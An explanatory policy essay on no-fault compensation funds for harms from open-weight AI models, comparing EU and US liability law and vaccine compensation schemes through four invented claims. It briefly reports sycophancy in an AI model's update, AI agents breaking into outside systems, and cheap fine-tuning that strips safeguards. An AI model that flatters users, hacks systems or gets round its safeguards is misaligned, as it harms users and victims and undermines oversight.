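# No-fault compensation funds for harms caused by openly released AI models

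## Why harm from openly released models is hard to compensate

A no-fault compensation fund pays people for a defined kind of harm without requiring proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. Governments run such funds for vaccine injuries, accidents and workplace injuries. A publicly financed fund could in principle do the same for people harmed by open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. No country is known to operate a fund like this for AI, so most of the evidence on how one would work comes from the older schemes, and conclusions about AI have to be inferred from them.

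A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models published with their weights, training data and code. A model counts as open-weight if the public can download its weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because outsiders lack the training data and code needed to rebuild them. Although this distinction is important to researchers, it matters very little to a person the model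 has harmed, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

### From the releaser to the person harmed

Several parties often handle an open-weight model before it harms anyone. The releaser, the person or organisation that first publishes the weights, uploads them to a host. The best-known host is Hugging Face, a public repository that held more than two million models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A modifier downloads the model and changes it, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and may upload the result as a new model. A deployer runs the original or altered version in a product, service or workflow. The person harmed may never have knowingly used AI.

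Real chains may include five modifiers or none, and one person can fill several roles. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, so a fraudster can modify and deploy a model at home without any company seeing it. Much of the traffic is ordinary, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of a single OpenAI release, gpt-oss-120b, at more than three million a month. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most used models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. Businesses were using such cheaper systems for routine coding, summarising and customer service. Harm will therefore come from both ordinary commerce and crime.

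Four invented claims show the range.

- Claim A: A woman finds sexual images of herself online. Someone she cannot identify made them from her holiday photographs, using an image model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned for that purpose from an open-weight original.
- Claim B: An intruder sets an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, to break into the network of a firm with twelve employees. The agent runs on an open-weight model. It destroys the firm's customer records and the backups.
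- Claim C: A clinic uses an app that advises on drug doses. The app's maker built it on an open-weight model and fine-tuned that model on medical notes. The app recommends too much of a blood thinner, a nurse follows the advice, and the patient spends three weeks in hospital with internal bleeding.
- Claim D: A pensioner sends his savings to a stranger after a telephone call in his granddaughter's voice, which a fraudster had cloned with a downloaded speech model.

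In claim C, the patient knows the clinic, the clinic knows the app's maker, and the maker knows which model it downloaded. In the other three claims, the victim doesn't know the wrongdoer, who intends to stay anonymous. The victim could hope to name only the releaser and the host, and neither of them made the images, broke into the network or placed the call.

### What changes once the weights are public

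Publishing a model's weights weakens or removes several means a company would otherwise have to limit harm and compensate for it. If the same four harms had come from a model that people could reach only through a company's servers, the company could have identified its customers, watched for misuse, cut off abusive accounts and corrected the model for everyone at once. It would also have had revenue from the service to pay a judgment.

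Developers cannot recall an openly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI has no such option. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had already written in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release has no "undo" function and that developers cannot make users install a patch. A host can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies survive on other sites and on private disks. For compensation, users' failure to install patches may matter more than the survival of copies after a takedown. The releaser in claim C could discover the dosing flaw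 and publish a corrected model the same week, yet the old one could still injure patients for years. Where many applications rely on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them together, and a fund would then receive its claims in clusters.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from openly released models. Developers commonly surround a model with filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to compromise them. The experimenters used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models that offer fine-tuning share this weakness, but OpenAI can inspect what customers submit and close the service. Some open releases have weak safeguards to begin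 with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Well-meaning people can also weaken safeguards, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less cautious. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss the change. The app maker in claim C may have weakened the safeguards this way when it fine-tuned the model on its medical notes. If so, the releaser published a model that behaved acceptably, the app maker added data that looked acceptable, and neither had any sign that the combination was dangerous.

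It can also be hard to identify who caused the harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a releaser cannot observe who runs its model or trace a particular misuse to its source. This carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, which released GLM-5.3. Users can also remove the hidden marks that some developers build into a model to label its output. The woman in claim A may therefore be unable to show which model produced the images, let alone who ran it.

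Finding the releaser may not help either. The releaser may have earned nothing from the copy that did the damage. It may be a university group or a hobbyist with no assets worth pursuing, or a large company with no office in the victim's country. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so victims in Europe or America will often face a company with no office in their country.

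Licences do not ensure that victims are compensated. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that traditional open-source licences cannot exclude a field of use. Such licences also usually rest on copyright, and it is doubtful that copyright covers model weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between releaser and modifier can settle which of them bears the risk of liability. Such a contract does not help a victim who cannot pursue a claim against either of them.

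### One accident under three rules

Tort law lets an injured person sue for money from the party responsible. The most familiar basis for such a suit is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the patient in claim C would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the bleeding. For example, the app's maker might never have checked its doses against a standard reference, or the nurse might have overlooked a figure any nurse should have questioned. If everyone took reasonable care and the model still made an error, the patient would recover nothing.

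Under strict liability, the maker has to pay if the app caused the harm, even if it tested the app thoroughly. Actual statutes tend to add conditions, such as proof of a defect. But the patient still has to identify a particular defendant, bring it before a court and hope that it is solvent.

Under a no-fault scheme, the patient applies to the fund and shows that they have an injury of the kind it covers and that the app's advice caused it. The fund pays the same whether the maker was careful, careless, bankrupt or unknown. It may then bring a recovery action, its own claim against the party responsible, and would have reason to if the maker had skipped its testing. Proving causation could still be as hard before a fund as before a judge, because the patient was ill before the app gave any advice and the harm done by the wrong dose must be separated from the course of the illness.

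Strict liability would help the patient considerably but do almost nothing for the woman, the firm or the pensioner, because they lack a defendant who can pay. The fraudster in claim D, for example, is clearly at fault, and a looser standard of fault would not make the fraudster any easier to find. A fund would give these three claimants a payer. Lawmakers could instead make the releaser strictly liable for whatever strangers do with its model, but the appeal of that option depends on how much one values open release.

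### The case for and against open release

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla, is the advocates' fullest recent statement. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among suppliers, and leave customers in control of their data. The clinic in claim C might have chosen an open-weight model so that patient records would never leave the building. The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and adapt, and that relying on a handful of closed models would leave everyone exposed if one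 of them failed. Tse and colleagues add that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights.

Gomes makes the argument that a restrictive government would probably find hardest to answer. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and most countries cannot train an advanced model at all, so downloaded weights are one of their few routes to AI that they control. Restriction would not end the demand, but would push users towards informal channels and offshore providers, where oversight is weaker still. Open-weight models are clearly used heavily, but the monetary value of that use is mostly inferred. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from figures for open-source software and open science.

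Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the letter with the central objection that wide access need not favour defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. Nobody can withdraw a released model, so a mistake of that kind would be permanent. The period in which defenders have better tools than attackers is also shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Supporters of open release often reply that one more model adds little to the risk from those already available. Bengio and colleagues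 accept that this "marginal risk" is worth measuring, but warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

Both camps have money at stake. Closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call that scrutiny potential regulatory capture. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications that open models make more valuable. The two camps disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", rejects a ban, and asks for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such testing might stop a model that helps to make weapons from being released online. It would probably do little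 about claims A, C and D, which don't require a near-frontier model and could arise from models already on thousands of disks.

### Three aims that pull against one another

A compensation scheme for harm from openly released models has to pay victims, preserve incentives to take care, and still allow developers to release models openly. Any two of these goals are fairly easy to combine, but meeting all three is harder.

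Governments could pay victims out of general taxation and give everyone in the chain a liability shield, a rule that bars or limits lawsuits against them. This would ensure that victims are paid and models can still be released openly. It would also invite moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost of harm. The maker in claim C could skip its testing and leave the public to pay for the bleeding. Victims can also become less careful. For example, the firm in claim B has less reason to keep a backup off its network if a fund will cover the loss.

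Charging releasers for the harm would restore some of their incentive to take care before publication, when their precautions work best. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues stress. A careful releaser can therefore reduce what it owes, but can avoid paying altogether only by keeping the weights private. Even ordinary negligence law can push releasers towards keeping them private. Developers will always be able to guard a closed model more tightly than an open one, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A court that measured reasonable care against the best-guarded closed model could end up treating publication itself as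 negligent.

The third combination preserves care and openness but provides little compensation. Victims can still sue careless deployers, and releasers can publish freely. The patient in claim C has someone to sue, but the other three victims mostly bear their own losses.

The conflict is sharper in some claims than in others. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial actors a reason to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. The fraudster and the maker of the sexual images never expected to pay anyone, so compensating their victims from a fund does very little to reduce deterrence for them, though it could weaken the releaser's incentive to make the model harder to abuse. Claim C involves a solvent business whose testing determines whether patients get hurt, so replacing its liability with a fund would give up much more deterrence.

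## What an injured person can recover under present law

The patient injured by a dosing app in claim C will have a much stronger case in Europe from 9 December 2026. On that day the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. The directive does little for the woman, the firm or the pensioner, and American law leaves them in much the same position.

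A directive takes effect through national statutes, which every member state has to pass by the same date. In a state that misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A new app that runs on an old model should come under the new rules, because the app is the product its maker is selling.

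### Europe's rule for defective products

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so the patient has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how they can reasonably be expected to use it. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

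Software counts as a product whether people install it or reach it over a network. The recitals to the European Union's directive, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, name AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. But they exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a bare file of weights, which is not source code but does nothing until another program runs it. The app in claim C is clearly a product.

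The new rules of proof probably matter most to someone injured by an AI system. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the app's maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and fine-tuning data. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, such as bleeding after too high a dose of blood thinner. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that the illness alone would have caused the bleeding.

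The maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse or pointing to a contract that limits its liability. But it has a defence if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may well use this defence often, since a model can fail in ways that no test revealed before release. Member states can withdraw the defence for particular categories of product.

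### Free software and the businesses that build on it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, this exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. Uploading software to an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. So a university group that publishes weights on Hugging Face is normally outside the directive, as is the hobbyist in claim A.

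Under European law, a business that builds free software into its own product is liable for the software's defects, so in the simplest open-weight case the company that put the model to commercial use already has to pay. If the app maker in claim C used a university's model, the patient can sue the app maker for a flaw that was in the weights from the start, but cannot sue the university. If a small commercial firm supplied a software component, the app maker can also agree by contract not to reclaim the money from that firm.

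The directive is less clear about large companies that give their model weights away. It covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and the recitals give a sponsoring campaign as an example. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid hosting looks commercial on that reading. It would reply that the recitals' examples of commercial open-source supply are software exchanged for a price or for personal data, and that a free download involves neither. Many open-weight licences also restrict use, so some of these models may not count as "free and open-source software". The claimant seems to have the better argument if the company sells access to the same model, but a weaker one if it sells nothing related.

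An injured person may be unable to recover from a Chinese releaser, even one that is clearly commercial. When a manufacturer is outside the Union, the directive allows a claim against its importer or authorised representative in the Union or, if there is neither, against a fulfilment service provider there. That term covers businesses that perform at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, a definition plainly written for physical goods. A developer in Lyon who downloads weights from a server abroad may not have dealt with any of these intermediaries.

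Anyone who substantially changes a product and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment. Oddly, if the releaser of an open-weight model predicts in that assessment that people will remove the safeguards, a commercial modifier who removes them may not count as a manufacturer.

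The exclusion leaves some people with nobody to sue under the directive. For example, someone might run a university's model on a laptop at home, ask it about a dose and be injured by following its bad advice. The injury is the same as the patient's in claim C, but no business stands between the releaser and the person harmed.

### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can recover, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. The recitals state that pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property) and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

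Under these limits, the firm in claim B and the pensioner in claim D cannot recover, whichever model the criminals used. The woman in claim A could recover only if the images had caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and she would still have to show that the model was defective and had a commercial manufacturer. An image model that produces what its modifier trained it to produce has arguably worked as intended.

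All three can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such suits easier, through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants who knew whom to sue but could not examine the system, though not those harmed by an anonymous wrongdoer.

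Incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into outside systems during testing have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss have pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. She may be right about supervision, but the Act's fines do not go to victims.

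### Suing a releaser in the United States

American tort law is mostly state law, and it offers few precedents for AI. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Any prediction of how a court would treat the releaser of an open-weight model therefore has to rest on ordinary tort doctrine.

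To win a negligence suit against the releaser of the model that ran the intruder's agent, the firm in claim B must show that the releaser owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. American courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for a stranger's crime, but they do so more readily when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant's own conduct increased the risk of it. A releaser whose pre-release tests showed that the model could break into networks would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

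Causation may be the harder step. If the firm argues that a careful releaser would have trained the model to refuse such requests, the releaser can answer that the intruder would have removed the refusals in an afternoon, so the harm would have happened anyway. This defence is stronger when the available safeguards are weaker. To overcome it, the firm would have to argue that publishing the weights at all was careless, and so ask a court to condemn open release itself. Because many states restrict negligence suits over purely financial loss, the firm might also have to persuade the court that destroyed records count as damaged property. The pensioner in claim D would find that restriction harder to avoid.

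Product liability depends less on carelessness, but it normally applies only to those in the business of supplying products, and it requires a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a court treated a chatbot app as a product and let the claim against its developer proceed, as the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. That ruling helps the patient in claim C against the app's maker, but much less against the releaser, because American courts usually don't hold the supplier of a sound general-purpose component liable if it took no part in designing the finished product. The patient would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the releaser had worked on the app.

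Fine-tuning complicates both kinds of suit because the releaser and the app's maker will dispute whether the flaw was there before it. An expert could compare the weights from before and after fine-tuning if the app's maker kept both. For that comparison, the woman in claim A would first need to know which model was used. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, has noted that victims can struggle to recognise that an AI system harmed them, let alone prove it. If the model ran on a private computer, no provider has logs that a court could demand.

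LawAI, a research institute, told US senators that existing law would compensate some victims well but would do too little to deter criminal misuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill before the Senate, would address parts of the problem by creating a federal right to sue developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists design defects, failures to warn and broken warranties among the grounds for suing. The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States. Deployers who modified or misused a system without permission could be liable too, though they could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). With open weights, the deployer is often easier to find than the developer,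 and sometimes neither can be found.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration argued in the autumn of 2026 that liability would make new safety rules unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents with their models at once and remedy the harm. A company that has openly released a model can hardly do either when someone it doesn't know is running the model on a home computer.

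Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that present law is adequate for these harms. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and Weil warns that when an AI agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, it may turn out that "no one could be liable". The statute fits claim B because a person intended the break-in, but the firm still has to find that person.

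Official policy is also inconsistent. The Fulcrum describes a 2026 federal policy framework under which developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools. If Congress followed both ideas, developers would be liable for agents that went wrong on their own but immune when criminals used the agents as intended, which is the situation in claims A, B and D.

Several bills would go further than the administration. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for developers and operators whose agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as placing reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. In any case about open weights, the parties would first dispute whether a limit that users can remove is reasonable. Hawley's call for new regulation was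 at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). An earlier Senate draft would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm from "their agents". That phrase fits a company's own agent much better than one a criminal assembled from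 downloaded weights, so the CLAIM Act's value to the firm in claim B would depend on how the final text treated the second kind of agent.

Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) from liability for "critical harms". To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage, according to a Wired article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The official synopsis mentions no fund to compensate victims who would lose their claims against developers.

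OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April, but by May its representative was telling the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". Miller (2026) reproduced the testimony in a later post, also titled *It's just a bill*. Experts had already told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable when a model kills, injures or severely distresses a child. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) recorded SB 3444 in committee on 22 May, and by July neither chamber had passed it.

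### Strict liability for catastrophes

The proposal with the most explicit rule for open weights is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, of July 2026. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, with no need to prove a defect. Harm is catastrophic if it reaches any of these levels:

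- 100 deaths, in one event or over twelve months across a single developer's models
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people, counted the same way
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months

Under the bill, a frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that develops or controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. The figure is in brackets so each legislature can choose its own. The bill exempts deployers, distributors, hosting providers, universities and businesses that only build on a model, though they remain liable under other laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the intended defendants as a small number of companies, such as OpenAI and Meta.

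A frontier developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights, or of any model derived from them, within five years of release. The drafting leaves unclear whether this clause replaces the general rule or adds to it. The general rule covers all catastrophic harm, with no foreseeability test or five-year limit. If the clause replaces that rule, developers that release weights would be treated somewhat more leniently than closed developers, but if it only adds to the rule, they could still be held liable after the five years end.

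On either reading, the clause weighs more heavily on open release in practice, because a developer that has openly released a model cannot limit its own losses by cutting off an attacker. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists among the drawbacks of strict liability that it might curtail open-source development. Supporters would answer that a company that can foresee a catastrophe from releasing a model should be deterred from releasing it. This is a serious reply when the model helps to make weapons, but a weaker one when the model's total harm passes the threshold only because millions of people use it.

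None of the four hypothetical claims is catastrophic on its own. The patient in claim C could qualify under the ARCH Act only if the same flaw injured at least 499 other people within twelve months and a court counted injuries from different apps together. Someone deciding whether to sue may not know how many others were injured. The image-generation and voice-cloning models behind claims A and D would probably fall below the compute threshold anyway.

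A companion bill on product liability has no such threshold of harm. In the version summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the frontier developer remains the manufacturer unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. Because it is widely known that users fine-tune open weights and remove safeguards, a developer that releases them could seldom claim that such changes were unforeseeable.

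### The four claims in both systems

Under the law in force and the new European rules, the four claimants have roughly these prospects. The American entries and those under national European law vary from place to place.

| Claim | Law | Possible defendant | What the victim must prove | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sexual images | EU | Maker of the images; modifier; releaser | Violation of privacy under national law, or a defect and a recognised psychological injury under the directive | Maker unknown; hobbyist not commercial; privacy harm alone excluded |
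| A: sexual images | US | Maker of the images; modifier; releaser | Violation of privacy by the maker, or careless release that led to the images | Maker unknown; no proof of which model; a stranger's wrongdoing intervenes |
| B: destroyed records | EU | Intruder; releaser | Fault under national law | Intruder unknown; directive excludes companies and work data |
| B: destroyed records | US | Intruder; releaser | Intentional break-in, or careless release that made a difference | Intruder unknown; safeguards removable; limits on suing for financial loss |
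| C: wrong dose | EU | App maker; clinic; commercial releaser | Defect and causation, with help from presumptions; fault for the clinic | Existing illness; an app maker without money |
| C: wrong dose | US | App maker; clinic; possibly releaser | Defect or carelessness, and causation | Technical evidence; dispute over who introduced the flaw |
| D: cloned voice | EU | Fraudster; releaser | Fraud or fault under national law | Fraudster unknown; directive excludes pure economic loss |
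| D: cloned voice | US | Fraudster; releaser | Fraud, or careless release that led to the loss | Fraudster unknown; limits on suing for financial loss |

### No right to sue, or nobody able to pay

All four victims have a right to sue somebody, but that right is of no use to the woman, the firm and the pensioner while the wrongdoers remain anonymous.

A pensioner who loses his savings to a skilled human mimic is just as unlikely to recover them as one deceived by an AI imitation. Open weights make the problem worse mainly because a fraudster can run the model without relying on a company. Supporters of a fund for AI victims alone would therefore have to justify why only the pensioner deceived by AI should be compensated.

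Even a well-known defendant may be unable to pay. Kahn's newsletter of October 2026 reported that Character.ai, the developer in the leading American chatbot case, had filed for bankruptcy. The app maker in claim C might be a start-up with one product and no insurance. The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, even though the smallest losses it covers could ruin many of them.

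In other cases the law gives no right to compensation, and the reason affects whether a fund should pay. European lawmakers left out data used for work partly to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits, so a fund that paid the firm in claim B would reverse that choice. A person who follows a university model's bad advice at home has no claim because lawmakers excluded non-commercial open-source software to protect research, not because they thought the injury did not deserve compensation. A fund could compensate that person without burdening the university, so this is the gap a no-fault scheme is best suited to fill.

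The directive leaves room for a compensation fund. Member states may use existing sectoral compensation schemes or create new ones for victims of a defective product who go unpaid because nobody is liable under the directive or because those liable are insolvent. These schemes should be "preferably not funded by public revenue", which discourages tax funding but doesn't forbid it. This provision presupposes a defect. The recitals better support a scheme that pays without proof of a defect, because they leave compensation outside the liability system to the member states and mention existing schemes for medicines that cause harm without being defective. If a fund paid the patient in claim C and national law transferred the patient's rights to it, the fund could sue the app's maker under the directive.

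## How vaccine, accident and workers' compensation schemes work

Existing no-fault schemes differ in what triggers a payment, who pays and how far the claimant gives up the right to sue. For example, a warehouse worker who earns $1,000 a week might hurt her shoulder and be unable to work for 35 weeks. The compensation she could get depends on whether the cause was a flu vaccine, a COVID-19 vaccine, a fall at home, a car crash or a collapsing shelf at work.

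### Vaccine injuries in the United States

A worker injured when a pharmacist injected a flu vaccine too high in her arm has to start with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market. She files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, so neither the pharmacist nor the manufacturer has to defend the case. *Petitions for compensation*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a sworn statement and medical records showing that she received a covered vaccine, that it caused her injury and that the effects lasted more than six months. The six-month requirement doesn't apply if the injury caused death or required both a hospital stay and surgery. She has three years from the first symptom to file.

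An injury table makes her claim much easier. The table lists injuries that the programme presumes a vaccine caused if the first symptom appears within a set time. In October 2026 it listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Shoulder injury is listed for 15 of the 16, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). If her pain began within that time, the worker does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can still defeat the claim by proving another cause. People with other injuries can also claim, but they have to prove causation.

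According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), medical reviewers in the health department next examine the records, and Justice Department lawyers state whether the government contests the claim. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides first whether the claimant is entitled to compensation and then how much. Special masters can hold a hearing or decide on the documents alone. The law allows only eight of them nationwide. About 60% of successful claims end in a settlement, in which the government typically pays without conceding that the vaccine caused the injury. A decision usually takes two to three years, according to Rizek's official presentation, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025). Either side can appeal to a judge of the Court of Federal Claims and then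 to a federal appeals court.

Under the U.S. Code, the worker could recover all her lost earnings, about $35,000, plus the treatment costs that her health insurance did not pay. She could also receive up to $250,000 for pain, suffering and emotional distress. If the vaccine had killed her, her estate would have received a fixed $250,000. Congress has never raised either figure, so inflation has cut their value by more than half since the programme opened in 1988. The programme does not pay punitive damages. But the law sets no overall limit on an award, and someone who needs constant care must receive enough to go on living at home. For a severely injured child, the money for care can far exceed the payment for pain.

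The programme also pays the worker's lawyer, who may not charge her anything extra. It can pay a losing claimant's lawyer too, if the claimant acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. In an ordinary American injury suit, the lawyer usually takes a share of the winnings and so has little reason to accept a small or doubtful case.

### Leaving the vaccine programme to sue

A worker injured by a vaccine cannot sue the pharmacist who gave it or the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). Once the judgment is final, she has 90 days to accept it or to reject it and go to court. If she does not respond, she is considered to have accepted it under *Authority to bring actions*, a section of the U.S. Code. Accepting means giving up her claims against both the pharmacist and the manufacturer. If she rejects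 an award, she loses it, even if a court later gives her nothing.

People who sue a vaccine manufacturer usually have a poor chance of winning. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, a manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were unavoidable even though it prepared the vaccine properly and supplied proper directions and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court held that this provision bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. A manufacturer can still be liable for a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, although its warnings are presumed adequate if it followed the federal drug rules. Suits against AI developers rely heavily on claims of defective design, so an AI fund that copied the VICP's liability protection would remove one of the main grounds for suing them.

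If the special master has not decided a claim within 240 days, not counting suspensions, the claimant may withdraw it and sue. Congress added this option in 1989 to keep cases moving, but because decisions take two to three years, the 240-day limit works mainly as a waiting period before a lawsuit. Some lawyers now appear to file petitions only so that they can withdraw them and sue. Hundreds of people sued the drug company Merck over its Gardasil vaccine in 2022, most of them after going through the VICP. The chief special master refused to pay the lawyer of one such claimant, remarking that the same lawyer had started and then withdrawn about 320 cases.

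### What the vaccine programme covers

Three bodies must act before the VICP covers a new vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress must tax it, and the health secretary must put it on the injury table. To add an injury, the secretary must consult an advisory commission of health professionals, lawyers and members of the public, publish a proposal and allow 180 days for comments. The health department proposed adding shoulder injuries in 2015 and added them in 2017. It issued a rule to remove them in January 2021 but later rescinded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). When a change to the table makes people eligible, they have two years to file claims for injuries up to eight years old.

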